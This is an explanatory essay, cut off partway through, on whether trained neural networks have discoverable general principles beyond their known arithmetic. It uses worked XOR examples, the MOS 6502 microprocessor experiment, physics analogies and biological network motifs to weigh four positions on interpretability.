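# Do neural networks have general principles to discover, or is it enough to know their arithmetic and behaviour?

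## What the disagreement is about

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and applies a fixed rule to the sum. Such networks recognise faces, translate between languages and run chatbots. Designers set up a network full of adjustable numbers, called weights, without specifying how it should do these tasks. A computer then changes the weights in small steps until the network does well on a large set of examples.

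Engineers know every operation a neural network performs and can record every number in it. Anyone with access to a trained network can also give it inputs and observe its outputs. People disagree about whether there is anything else worth discovering. Some researchers expect general principles, like the laws of physics. Others think that the arithmetic is already the explanation, that only behaviour needs explaining, or that training leaves no tidy design to discover.

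### Units, layers and the training rule

A single unit computes

y = g(w·x + b)

Here x is a list of input numbers, w is a list of weights (one for each input) and b is one extra number, the bias. The expression w·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The unit adds b to this sum and applies a fixed nonlinear function g to the result, and it does nothing else. A common choice of g leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1, the weights 0.5 and −2, and the bias 0.25. The sum is then 1 − 2 + 0.25 = −0.75, so the unit's output is 0. If the second weight were −1, the sum and the output would both be 0.25.

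A layer is a set of units that share the same inputs but have their own weights, and the outputs of one layer serve as the inputs of the next. A network with two layers between input and output computes

f(x) = W₃ g(W₂ g(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where each W is a table with all the weights of one layer. The function g is what makes stacking worthwhile, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, and without g the whole tower would collapse into a single layer.

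The number of weights grows quickly with the size of the network. In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) trained a toy network with 902 units (one input, three layers of 300 and one output) and about 180,600 weights. A face-recognition network they describe has 140 million adjustable numbers, and GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has more than 1.5 billion.

To train a network, engineers first choose a loss L, a number that measures how wrong its answers are on the examples. Then they apply one rule again and again:

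w ← w − η∇L

The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small learning rate η and subtracts the result from the weights, which moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For a network with one weight and the loss (w − 3)², starting at w = 1 gives a loss of 4 and a gradient of −4. With η = 0.1, the weight moves to 1.4 and the loss falls to 2.56. Real training repeatedly updates all the weights at once, usually with a small batch of examples at each step.

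People choose four things when they train a network, which Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*: the architecture (how the units connect), the data, the task (the loss to reduce) and the learning rule, including the random values from which the weights start. Nobody chooses the final weights or designs the abilities that come with them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that developers design the training process and the network learns the rest. Simon and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to "complexity" rather than "opacity". Every weight and gradient can be read, but it is hard to follow how the four ingredients interact over a long run of training, when each weight's best next step depends on all the others.

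### A chess program at three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis for anything that processes information, and a hand-coded chess program illustrates them.

The computational level covers what the program does. Given a position, it picks a move that helps it win. The algorithmic level covers how it picks the move. The program might look up stored positions, or it might examine every line of play three moves deep and score the results by counting pieces. The implementation level covers the code and, below that, the processor that runs it.

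Complete knowledge of one level does not automatically reveal the next. A person with a chess program's full source code still has to work out that the program looks three moves ahead, and a person who knows only that it plays chess does not know this. An opponent would want to know the search depth, because the program will miss a threat that takes four moves to appear.

For a neural network, the implementation level is the formula above plus the list of weights. The top level is the task, for instance predicting the next word of a text. The task specifies what the network should do on its training examples, but not what it will do with an input unlike any of them. A network differs from a handwritten program at the middle level, the method. A programmer wrote the chess program's search method. In a chess-playing network, training determined the method, which could be memorised positions,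 piece-counting, some form of looking ahead or a mixture that has no name. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for this reason describes networks as "structurally transparent", while their inner workings elude understanding.

Simon and colleagues divide current research into levels roughly like Marr's. They compare the mathematical theory of training to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to identify the parts and algorithms inside a trained network) to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology.

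### Existence, discovery and worth

Much of the argument goes wrong because people treat three questions as one: whether general principles exist, whether people can find them, and whether finding them is worth the effort.

Here, a general principle is a statement that holds across many networks and predicts something their designers did not already put in. "Wider layers have more weights" holds for every network but fails the second condition. A formula that correctly predicts the error of large networks from measurements of much smaller ones would meet both. A description of the algorithm inside one network becomes a general principle only if other networks turn out to use the same algorithm, or better, if somebody can predict which networks will.

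Neural networks may have no general principles to discover. SE Gyges, whose essay *Do we understand how neural networks work?* describes what engineers do and do not know, predicts that some more advanced systems will have no explanation shorter than the systems themselves. If training has removed all redundancy, any summary of the network leaves out something that matters. This seems possible, but it concerns a full explanation of one network's behaviour. Cruder regularities could still hold across thousands of networks, just as we can state how the pressure of a gas depends on its temperature without tracking each molecule.

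Whether researchers discover a principle depends on what they already know as well as on the network. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) discusses a small network that learned modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock) using Fourier analysis, the mathematics of waves and rotations. Researchers could decode its method only because they recognised Fourier analysis. If the method had relied on mathematics nobody had developed yet, the weights would presumably have looked like noise to them. So the fact that theorists have worked on neural networks for decades without producing a complete theory, which sceptics point out, is a reason to doubt that discovery is near, but a much weaker reason to doubt that there is anything to discover.

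Whether general principles are worth searching for depends on what one wants from a network. Gyges points out that people drive cars without knowing how the engine works, and doctors prescribe medicines whose molecular action nobody fully understands. Gyges thinks this lack of understanding matters most in research, where it makes it harder to verify that a model will do what its makers want. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador raises a different concern in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (2026), which compares prediction without understanding to epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers used for a thousand years to forecast the positions of planets. The forecasts were useful, but they also let astronomers keep the wrong picture of the solar system all that time.

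One can consistently believe that general principles exist and can be discovered, but are not worth discovering. In the argument "networks work fine without a theory, so there is nothing to explain", the conclusion does not follow, because the premise is about whether the principles are worth discovering and the conclusion is about whether they exist.

### Four positions

**General principles.** Simon and colleagues argue that a quantitative theory of training is already emerging, and propose calling it learning mechanics. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has a related expectation based on biology. Wentworth's *Book Review* of a textbook by the systems biologist Uri Alon describes how the recurring circuit patterns in living cells ended Wentworth's belief that evolved systems and deep networks must be opaque. Simon and colleagues mostly look for laws about coarse averages over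 a whole network as it trains, while Wentworth expects to find recognisable structure in the finished system, so either could be right without the other.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote in 2023 that they understood a trained network's mathematics exactly, but not why that mathematics leads to the behaviour they see (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel reject such statements in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). They argue that people do know how networks work, because people designed and built the mechanism, know what it is for and know what function they are asking it to approximate. They also argue that it shows little if a network sometimes surprises its makers, since pendulums and databases do too.

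The **behaviour-first** position has few manifestos and is mainly an engineering habit. Engineers treat the network as a product, test it thoroughly on the work it is meant to do, and fix what fails. Some writers do defend this position, or something close to it. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* calls the demand for internal explanations a double standard, because no science has explained comparably complex systems in that way. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that years of looking for mechanisms have failed to give insight into behaviour. Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, separate networks that scientists use as models of the brain from networks that people use as statistical and engineering tools. Behaviour-first thinking suits the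 tools far better, because a model of the brain that only matched behaviour would leave out most of what a neuroscientist wanted from it.

**Direct fit.** Hasson and colleagues hold that blind optimisation produces both brains and artificial networks, fitting them closely to a densely sampled world without extracting the simple rules behind it. They say observers then misread the results "in terms of elegant design principles". They deny that a network contains a neat design to be discovered, but they do give general conditions under which such fitting succeeds, including a structured world and dense, wide sampling of it. The view sometimes attributed to them, that nothing general is true of networks, is therefore too strong.

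These positions are more compatible than the tone of the debate suggests. Simon and colleagues accept everything Guest and colleagues say about the known mechanism except that it suffices, and they also expect research on behaviour to be necessary. Direct fit goes well with putting behaviour first, because Hasson and colleagues credit the success of modern networks to a strict focus on task performance. Direct fit is even compatible with learning mechanics, since simple laws could govern how the loss falls during training even if the insides of the trained network were disordered. The sharpest conflict is between Wentworth and Hasson's group, who both start from evolution but draw opposite conclusions about what an optimised system looks like inside.

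### What would count as evidence

A network that performs well is evidence for none of the four positions, because all of them predict it.

The case for general principles depends on whether researchers can use them to make correct predictions in advance about networks other than the ones that suggested them. Simon and colleagues propose a demanding test based on scaling laws, which are measured formulas for how a network's error falls as its size, data or computation grows. Researchers currently have to measure how fast the error falls. A good theory should derive that rate beforehand, but Simon and colleagues say none can yet do so reliably in realistic settings. If every new architecture and dataset continued to need a new fit, the hope for deep laws would weaken, though the fitted formulas might still be useful. To test Wentworth's version of the case, researchers have to examine the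 insides of trained networks and see whether a few patterns recur more often than they would in randomly wired networks.

The informative test of direct fit uses inputs outside the range of the training data. A network that has learned the rule behind its examples should handle these inputs correctly, and one that has only fitted the examples should fail, as the toy network of Hasson and colleagues did. Success is stronger evidence against direct fit than failure is for it, because a network with orderly parts could also fail if those parts work only within the training range. With very large training sets, it also becomes hard to say which inputs are outside that range.

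Putting behaviour first assumes that tests predict a network's future behaviour at least as well as inspecting its internals does. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding* reports a pilot experiment that compares the two approaches on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small language model. On inputs unlike those used to fit the predictors, a simple readout of the model's internal activity did no better than chance, while measures of its behaviour remained informative. One pilot with one kind of readout on one small model settles very little, but it makes the right sort of comparison. The strongest evidence against the position would be a fault that thorough testing missed and inspection caught before it did harm.

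The known-arithmetic view is the hardest of the four to test, because it is partly about the word "understanding". Guest and colleagues complain that this is not a technical term in these debates, and no experiment can settle how people ought to use it. But the claim that the arithmetic is sufficient can be tested. Suppose two people want to know where a network will fail. Both have the formula, the weights, the training data and the objective, but only the second knows which algorithm the network uses. If the second person can regularly name the failures in advance, while the first can find them only by running the network, then knowing the arithmetic is not enough.

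## Whether knowing the arithmetic is enough

Guest and colleagues gave the clearest recent defence of the known-arithmetic view in a preprint posted in May 2026. They criticise mysterianism, the idea in philosophy of mind that humans cannot understand the mind. They write that applying that idea to machines people have built is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst".

Most researchers who complain that they do not understand neural networks are not mysterians in this sense. Sripada (2026), in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, uses the word in a milder sense, for the bewilderment of people who are sure that the mind is physical machinery but have little idea how it works. Someone can be bewildered by a neural network in the same way and still accept that it contains only arithmetic. So the argument has to work against this milder complaint too.

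### From one unit to a billion

Guest and colleagues start from what people know about every network: its mechanism, its purpose and the function it is supposed to approximate. Hardly anyone disputes this. The step from there to understanding the whole network is about size, and it runs through logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

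p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The weighted sum w·x + b is the same one that a unit in a neural network computes, and the rest of the formula squeezes the result between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. A hospital could use the formula to estimate from age and blood pressure whether a patient will be readmitted within a month. People don't call it a black box, even though it is a neural network with one unit. Guest and colleagues think that having thousands of units, all doing much the same sum, brings no new kind of mechanism, and that understanding one unit therefore carries over to many.

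This reasoning would also imply that anyone who understands a transistor understands every computer chip, and that anyone who can follow one line of code can follow any program. Guest and colleagues could accept this, since experts do know in general how chips and programs work. But a programmer needs to know more than the programming language to find a fault in an unfamiliar program.

Guest and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that pendulums can be unpredictable too. The standard example is a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Its equations fit on a few lines, but nobody can forecast its swing for long, because a tiny error in the measured starting position grows exponentially. So they are right that being surprised by a system does not by itself prove ignorance of how it works.

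Physicists have a short description of the pendulum but lack a perfect measurement of where it started. Anyone who has a trained network's weights, its input and any random numbers the system uses can compute the output exactly by running the network. But people lack a short description they could use to predict what the network will do on a whole class of inputs without running it on each one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, respond to the premise that people "designed and built" the mechanism by saying that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". Designing a machine is normally good evidence of understanding it, because the designer chose each part to do a job. Nobody chooses a network's weights, so designing a network is much weaker evidence of understanding it.

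### Two networks for one task

The exclusive-or (XOR) task is small enough that a reader can check the step from one unit to many. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when exactly one input is 1.

No single logistic unit can compute XOR, whatever its weights. To give a probability below one half for (0, 0) and above one half for (1, 0) and (0, 1), the unit needs b < 0, w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than −b, which is positive. The unit therefore also gives a probability above one half for (1, 1), where it should be below.

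Two units and an output that adds them up are enough. Write relu for the common unit rule that turns negative sums into zero. Then

relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2·relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four inputs. In effect this network counts the ones and cancels the count when it reaches two. But there is another way to do it:

relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

This network outputs the size of the difference between its inputs. It also gives 0, 1, 1 and 0. The two networks give the same outputs for every input in the task but different outputs for others.

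| x₁ | x₂ | Counting network | Comparing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The claim that more units bring no new kind of mechanism is true of what the networks contain, since both have only weighted sums and relu. But two units together can do something that no single unit can, so understanding what one unit can do is not enough to understand what a pair can do.

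A defender of the known-arithmetic view can reasonably reply that we don't need a separate science of algorithms to understand these networks, because we can work everything out by hand from the arithmetic. For the counting network, let s be x₁ + x₂. When s is between 0 and 1, the second relu is zero and the output is s. When s is above 1, the output is s − 2(s − 1), or 2 − s. The output therefore rises to 1 and then falls, which accounts for every row of the table.

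The reply succeeds in this case, but it depends on having the weights and doing the derivation. The two networks have the same kind of units, the same purpose and the same target function, so knowing the three things Guest and colleagues list is not enough to identify which network one has.

### When nobody has a short derivation

The same algebra gets out of hand quickly. With two inputs, each relu unit draws a line across the plane of possible inputs and is silent on one side of it. In every region between the lines, the network follows a different linear formula. A layer of n units can produce up to

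1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

regions. Two units give at most four, which anyone can work through on paper. Three hundred units give up to 45,151, and that is with only two inputs. A photograph has many thousands, and each further layer can divide the regions again.

Mathematicians also cannot always avoid the case-by-case work. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether any input within a certain range pushes a network's output above a safe limit. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that questions of this kind about ReLU networks are NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, which is still an open question, no method can answer them quickly for every network, though particular networks may be far easier to check.

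Size alone does not make a network hard to understand. Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs and should output 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Extending the counting network does the job:

relu(s) − 2·relu(s − 1) + 2·relu(s − 2) − 2·relu(s − 3) + …

where s is now the sum of all the inputs. With 1,000 units, this network has a million weights between its inputs and its units, yet one sentence describes its output for all 2^1000 combinations of zeros and ones. Whether a large network has a short description depends on how its weights fit together. Gyges suspects that some networks have none, while Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, argue that deep networks are difficult to understand but that nothing fundamental forces scientists to trade understanding for predictive power. The arithmetic is equally compatible with both opinions.

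People mostly find out what today's language models do by trying them. Gyges gives the example of asking a chatbot for a poem about bees in a particular metre. Gyges knows the training method and can explain in general why poems and bees are in the data, but nobody can tell from the training code which poem the chatbot will write, or what in the weights makes the poem scan.

The phrase "black box" blurs two claims that Henry (2026) separates in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*. One is that nobody can look inside a model, and the other is that nobody has finished understanding what is there. Only people without access to the weights are unable to look inside. Henry compares the unfinished understanding to research on a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does. The comparison is a little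 unfair to the view that knowing the arithmetic is enough, because the diagram leaves out much of how strongly and in what way the neurons affect each other, while people with the weights of an artificial network have that information.

### Whether only the data is unknown

Guest and colleagues think the unknown part of a trained network is the data, which the network stores in compressed form, much as a database stores records its engineers have never read. They write that "more data is what changed" since the early days of neural networks, with datasets growing from nine thousand data points in 1988 to more or less everything people can reach on the internet in 2025.

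The XOR networks are a problem for this account. Both fit the same four examples, so they store the same data, and any engineer can read all of it. They still give different answers for (0.5, 0.5). The difference comes from how each network generalizes to inputs that the examples don't cover.

Calling the process compression does not remove the difficulty, because there are many ways to compress. A program that adds any two numbers from 0 to 999 could store a million answers in a list. It could also store the hundred sums of single digits and the rule for carrying, which takes far less room and also works for numbers with ten digits. The writer Ted Chiang used a similar example in 2023 when comparing ChatGPT to a blurry copy of the web. To find out whether a network can add numbers it has never seen, a researcher needs to know which kind of compression it uses, which is a question about its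 algorithm.

Guest and colleagues also describe neural networks as statistical models that can supply only correlations. Two mathematical results are relevant to this claim. The first is that a network with one layer of hidden units can, if it has enough of them, approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs to any desired accuracy. The second concerns networks that run repeatedly and read their own earlier output, as a chatbot does when it writes out its reasoning. Some of these networks are Turing-complete, meaning that with unlimited time and memory they could carry out any procedure a computer can.

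So the statistical nature of a single unit does not imply that a whole network can only do statistics. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Real networks also have limited memory, and a network that runs only once performs a fixed number of steps. The theorems do not rule out that a trained language model is a huge collection of correlations. But if the same kind of units can carry out nearly any procedure, knowing that a system consists of such units tells us very little about which procedure it carries out.

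### Many parts and new laws

Physics has an older version of this dispute. Newton's laws explain how two billiard balls collide, and a simple gas is, to a good approximation, a very large number of small balls colliding. The question is whether someone who understands the collision already understands the gas.

Consider its pressure. A molecule of mass m that bounces between two walls a distance L apart at speed v strikes one of them every 2L/v seconds and delivers momentum 2mv each time. The average force is therefore mv²/L. Adding this up for N molecules that move in all directions in a volume V gives

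pressure = N·m·(average of v²) / 3V

The derivation uses only collisions, which fits the view that knowing the arithmetic is enough. But no single molecule has a pressure, and the formula works because it leaves out nearly everything about the individual molecules. Newton published his laws in 1687, but physicists didn't develop a general statistical theory of such systems until the second half of the nineteenth century. They arguably learned something about gases in between, even though they already knew the mechanism.

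The physicist Philip Anderson made a general argument from this sort of case in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that a scientist who knew those laws could work out the rest of the world from them. One of his examples is ammonia, a molecule shaped like a low pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top. The nitrogen flips through to the other side and back about thirty billion times a second, so over time it spends equal time on each side, as the symmetry of the underlying laws suggests. A sugar molecule obeys the same laws but is so much larger that it stays in its left-handed or right-handed form. A chemist who reasoned from the symmetry alone would wrongly expect sugar to behave like ammonia.

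By Anderson's argument, a network of a billion units could contain no new kind of mechanism, and understanding one unit could still not be enough to understand the network. This is a reason to look for general laws of neural networks, but only measurements on networks can show whether such laws exist. Gases have simple laws because their molecules are alike and their collisions scramble the details. Neural networks may be different, because training gives each unit different weights and may make the details matter.

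### Descriptions and interventions

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner use the term "re-description fallacy" for the common mistake of thinking that describing a language model as next-word prediction or matrix multiplication settles what it can or cannot do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that debates about whether a model reasons, for instance, are about the causes of its behaviour, and that a correct low-level description is compatible with many different causes. To find the causes, a researcher has to change one part of the model at a time and observe what happens.

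A researcher who could test only the four standard inputs could not tell the two intact XOR networks apart, but could do so after removing one unit from each. Removing the second unit from the counting network changes its outputs from 0, 1, 1, 0 to 0, 1, 1, 2. Only the output for (1, 1) is wrong, which shows that the unit cancels the count when both inputs are on. Removing the second unit from the comparing network makes only the output for (0, 1) wrong.

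The fallacy does apply to the claim that networks can provide only correlations. It applies less clearly to the rest of what Guest and colleagues say, because their main point is that people understand the machine, and a true description of how a machine is built is a kind of understanding. Millière and Buckner's argument applies equally to the opposite mistake of describing a model as "reasoning" or "planning" because its output looks that way, without checking what causes the output.

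### A microprocessor with no secrets

Interventions give clear answers when there are only two units. To test how well such methods work on something larger, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording chose a system that engineers already understood completely. For *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and analysed the chip the way neuroscientists analyse brains.

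In an analysis modelled on studies of brain damage, Jonas and Kording disabled each of the chip's transistors in turn and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors were needed by only one game, such as Donkey Kong. These transistors belong to general-purpose circuits, for example for adding numbers, that only one game happens to use at that moment. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that they are specialised for that game, as a researcher might well do after finding the same pattern in a brain.

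Other methods did little better. Some transistors' activity tracked the brightness of the most recently drawn point on the screen, although they had no direct part in producing it. A method that summarises the activity of all the transistors in a few patterns did find real signals, including the chip's clock. But the results did not reveal the organisation an engineer would describe, with registers, an adding circuit and a unit for decoding instructions.

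This is a difficulty for the view that knowing the arithmetic is enough. Jonas and Kording had perfect knowledge of the chip's low level and could record every transistor and rerun the chip as often as they liked, but that did not give them the whiteboard drawing. Engineers have the drawing because other engineers planned the chip. Nobody has planned the inside of a trained network, so there is no drawing to consult.

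This is just as much a problem for people who hope to understand networks by looking inside them, since many of their methods come from neuroscience. The Transmitter's *Trading places* lists similar results from machine learning. Units can compensate for each other, so in the worst case researchers have to silence them in every combination to fully understand a network's circuits. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units, from 1,024 for ten units to more than 10^90 for 300. An intervention can also lead researchers to attribute a function to a group of units that does not normally perform it. A simplified picture of a network's activity can match its behaviour on the training data but fail on new data.

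*Modern Alchemy*, by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, explains such failures differently, arguing that cognitive scientists confuse two kinds of reverse engineering. European potters who tried to copy Chinese porcelain were copying a substance, and they succeeded when their product had the same properties as the original. Copying a computer is different, because quite different hardware can perform the same computation. Similar parts or correlated activity in two systems are therefore weak evidence about whether they compute in the same way. This seems a fair criticism of much of what Jonas and Kording tried. It also creates a problem for the known-arithmetic view, because if different procedures can compute the same function, knowing a network's function does not tell us which procedure it uses.

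It is debatable how much the microprocessor can tell us about neural networks. People designed it, its transistors switch on and off while a network's units vary smoothly, and three games are a strange set of behaviours. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes testing methods on trained networks instead, since researchers can record and alter everything in them. It warns against using only small, tidy, hand-picked examples, because they favour methods that find the simple mechanisms people already expect. By this standard, XOR is a poor test. Finding a mechanism nobody had thought of, and confirming it with further experiments, would be much stronger evidence that a method works.

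### Understanding the recipe instead

In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argue that scientists should explain a network through its architecture, objective and learning rule. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training the network has millions of weights, and they conclude that the code is much easier to understand than the result. They suspect that brains, too, are easier to understand through the rules of development and learning than through their finished wiring.

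This looks like a compromise between Guest and colleagues, who say the part people wrote is compact and intelligible, and their critics, who say a finished network is neither. But the recipe explains a network only if someone can work out what the recipe produces. The counting and comparing networks have the same architecture, two relu units and a sum, and both have zero error on the four examples. If training can reach either network, the result depends on the starting weights and the details of the learning rule.

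Small additions to the recipe can narrow the choice. Suppose the objective also includes a penalty equal to the sum of the squared weights and biases. For the counting network as written, the penalty is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 for the two units' inputs and 1 + 4 for the output, or 10 in total. For the comparing network, it is 4 + 2, or 6. Rescaling the weights without changing what the networks compute lowers the penalties to about 9.8 and 5.7, so the comparing network's is still smaller. A scientist who knew about the penalty could predict that training would favour comparing over counting, at least if it searched well enough to find both.

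Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that something similar happens in brains. Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, and brains have limited energy and space. When modellers train networks on a task under these constraints, the networks predict brain activity down to what individual neurons respond to. On this account, each biological detail rules out some solutions that would otherwise be equally good. If that holds widely, the recipe explains much more than Lillicrap and Kording's critics might expect. Explaining a network this way also takes more than knowing its arithmetic, since someone has to discover which few details matter.

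### What each side means by "understand"

Much of the disagreement is over what "understand" means. Guest and colleagues use it to mean knowing what a network's units do, how they connect, how training changes them and what people want from the result. In this sense people do understand neural networks, and a company that says nobody knows how its product works is making a false claim. Guest and colleagues suspect that the motive for such claims is to sell AI by making it seem mysterious. That may often be true, but a bad motive would not make the more careful versions of the claim false.

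Their critics want more than the arithmetic. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) says that an explanatory model should describe the causal relationships in the system and that people should be able to work with it in their heads. A complete list of weights meets the first requirement but, for a large network, not the second. For an XOR network, the explanation "It counts the ones and cancels at two" meets both. By the second requirement, people understand the XOR networks fully and large language models only in part.

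Researchers also disagree about what counts as a network's mechanism. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives a definition by the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, in which a mechanism performs its function through its parts, what the parts do and how they are organised. Guest and colleagues take the parts to be the units and the weights to give their organisation, so they consider the mechanism known. Interpretability researchers are looking for parts that do a particular job, such as the unit that cancels the count. In a large network, such a part could be a group of units or a pattern spread over many of them, and the list of weights does not show where one part ends and the next begins. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that an explanation in terms of such parts should be falsifiable, which helps keep researchers from accepting plausible stories without testing them.

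Some claims hold up in either sense. Neural networks contain nothing beyond ordinary computation, and surprising people does not make them special. Not knowing a network's algorithm is also no reason to think the network is conscious. But knowing a network's construction does not make further investigation unnecessary. Even for XOR, the construction became informative only after someone worked out what the weights do together, and no one can do that by hand for a large network.

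## Evidence from evolution and biological circuits

Natural selection shaped the circuits in living cells by keeping random changes that worked, which makes it a rough counterpart of gradient descent. Biologists have analysed these circuits for decades, and their results are evidence about whether optimised systems tend to have an order that people can discover.

In *Book Review*, Wentworth recalls a talk by a biologist who had evolved an electronic circuit on a computer and asked an electrical engineer to work out what it did. The engineer refused, because nobody had designed the circuit for people to understand. The biologist thought people could simulate organisms but should not expect to understand them either, because mutation connects things haphazardly.

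Alon, whose textbook changed Wentworth's mind, writes that evolution makes random changes but "converges again and again" on a small set of circuit elements. Wentworth's explanation for this order is that organisms face demands that vary separately, such as finding food and breathing, and selection gives them separate parts to match. If training works the same way, trained networks should also contain recognisable parts, and networks trained on data from the same world should resemble each other.

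### Counting patterns in a bacterium

In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off. The cell makes each of these proteins from a gene, so genes in effect regulate one another, and biologists can draw this regulation as a network. Alon uses one with 424 nodes and 519 connections. A network motif is a small pattern of connections that occurs much more often in the real network than in comparable random networks.

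The smallest motif is a gene that regulates itself. The real network has 40 of these loops. A random network with the same 424 nodes and 519 connections should have about 1.2 (519/424), because each connection has a 1 in 424 chance of ending at the node where it began.

In a feed-forward loop, X regulates Y, and X and Y both regulate Z. The expected number of these loops in a large random network is roughly the cube of the average number of connections per node, here 1.2³ or about 1.7, whereas Alon counts 42 in the actual network.

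These comparisons somewhat overstate the excess, because a few transcription factors regulate a great many genes, and triangles tend to form around such hubs anyway. In *Network Motifs*, Milo and colleagues (2002) therefore used random networks in which every node kept its real number of incoming and outgoing connections. They counted 40 feed-forward loops in *E. coli*, against 7 ± 3 in the random networks, so the hubs account for some of the excess but not most of it.

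Milo and colleagues also found the feed-forward loop in yeast, in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and in some computer chips, one of which had 424 loops where random networks had about 2. Food webs had different motifs. The group suggested that networks that process information share motifs that networks carrying energy do not. This is the kind of general principle in question, since it covers systems as different as bacteria and chips. But the evidence from the worm, the only nervous system in the comparison, is much weaker than the rest, with 125 loops against 90 ± 10 in random networks.

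An excess of loops also does not show that selection favoured them. *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?* (Camas and Poyatos, 2008) found that a neutral model, with no selection for motifs, also produces many of them. Transcription factors that regulate many genes often have targets in common, just as two people with thousands of acquaintances usually know some of the same people. If these shared targets are the main reason for the loops, that undermines the idea that selection favoured the loops for what they do. The regularity would still exist, and the shared targets would explain it.

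### One wiring diagram, several behaviours

Suppose gene Z switches on only when X and Y are both active. When a signal activates X, the cell starts to make Y, and the level of Y rises as

1 − e^(−t)

where 1 is the final level and t counts protein lifetimes. If Z needs Y at half its final level, it has to wait until t = ln 2, or about 0.7. A signal shorter than that never switches Z on. When X switches off, Z does too, immediately. The loop therefore ignores brief signals and responds to lasting ones, which Milo and colleagues suggest is useful in a noisy environment.

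Suppose instead that either X or Y is enough to switch Z on. The wiring diagram is the same, but Z now responds at once and, after a long signal, stays on for about 0.7 lifetimes once X has gone. This version filters out brief gaps in a signal instead of brief signals.

The bi-fan is a motif in which two genes both regulate the same two other genes. *Network motifs* (Ingram, Stumpf and Stark, 2006) modelled it with about 30 equations and found no characteristic behaviour. Depending on how the proteins combined, the bi-fan could require both inputs, respond to either, or just pass them through.

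Payne and Wagner (2015) made the most thorough check in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, simulating nearly 17 million three-gene circuits. Each wiring structure could produce between twelve and nearly thirty thousand distinct patterns of gene activity, and most patterns could be produced by more than one structure. Motifs are real regularities, but knowing only a circuit's motifs is often not enough to tell what it does.

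In a standard layer of an artificial network, the designers connect every unit to every unit in the next layer, so counting connection patterns would reveal nothing about what training did. Researchers who want to find motifs in a trained network have to look at the connection strengths, which the bacterial wiring diagram leaves out.

### Apparent waste that does a job

Some of the best cases in Alon's book are mechanisms that look wasteful until someone works out the reason for them. At each step, the ribosome, which builds proteins, has to pick the right molecule from many similar ones. After a molecule binds, the ribosome spends energy on a side reaction and then waits. A molecule that falls off during the wait has to start again.

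The delay reduces errors. Suppose right and wrong molecules are equally common, but right ones stay bound for 100 milliseconds on average and wrong ones for only 1. Then about 1 in 100 bound molecules is wrong at any moment. The side reaction marks the molecules bound at that moment. After 5 milliseconds, 95% (e^(−0.05)) of the right ones are still bound, but only 0.7% (e^(−5)) of the wrong ones are. The error rate falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 14,000, but the process uses some energy and loses 5% of the right molecules. The energy is needed to make the marking irreversible. If molecules could enter the marked state as easily as they leave it, the error rate would drift back to 1 in 100. Biologists call this kinetic proofreading, and the immune system also uses it.

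Readers of Wentworth's review objected that a part can have a function without being understandable. Even in a system too tangled to understand, most parts would do something useful, because selection tends to remove parts that use energy and do nothing. I think this objection is right about proofreading considered on its own.

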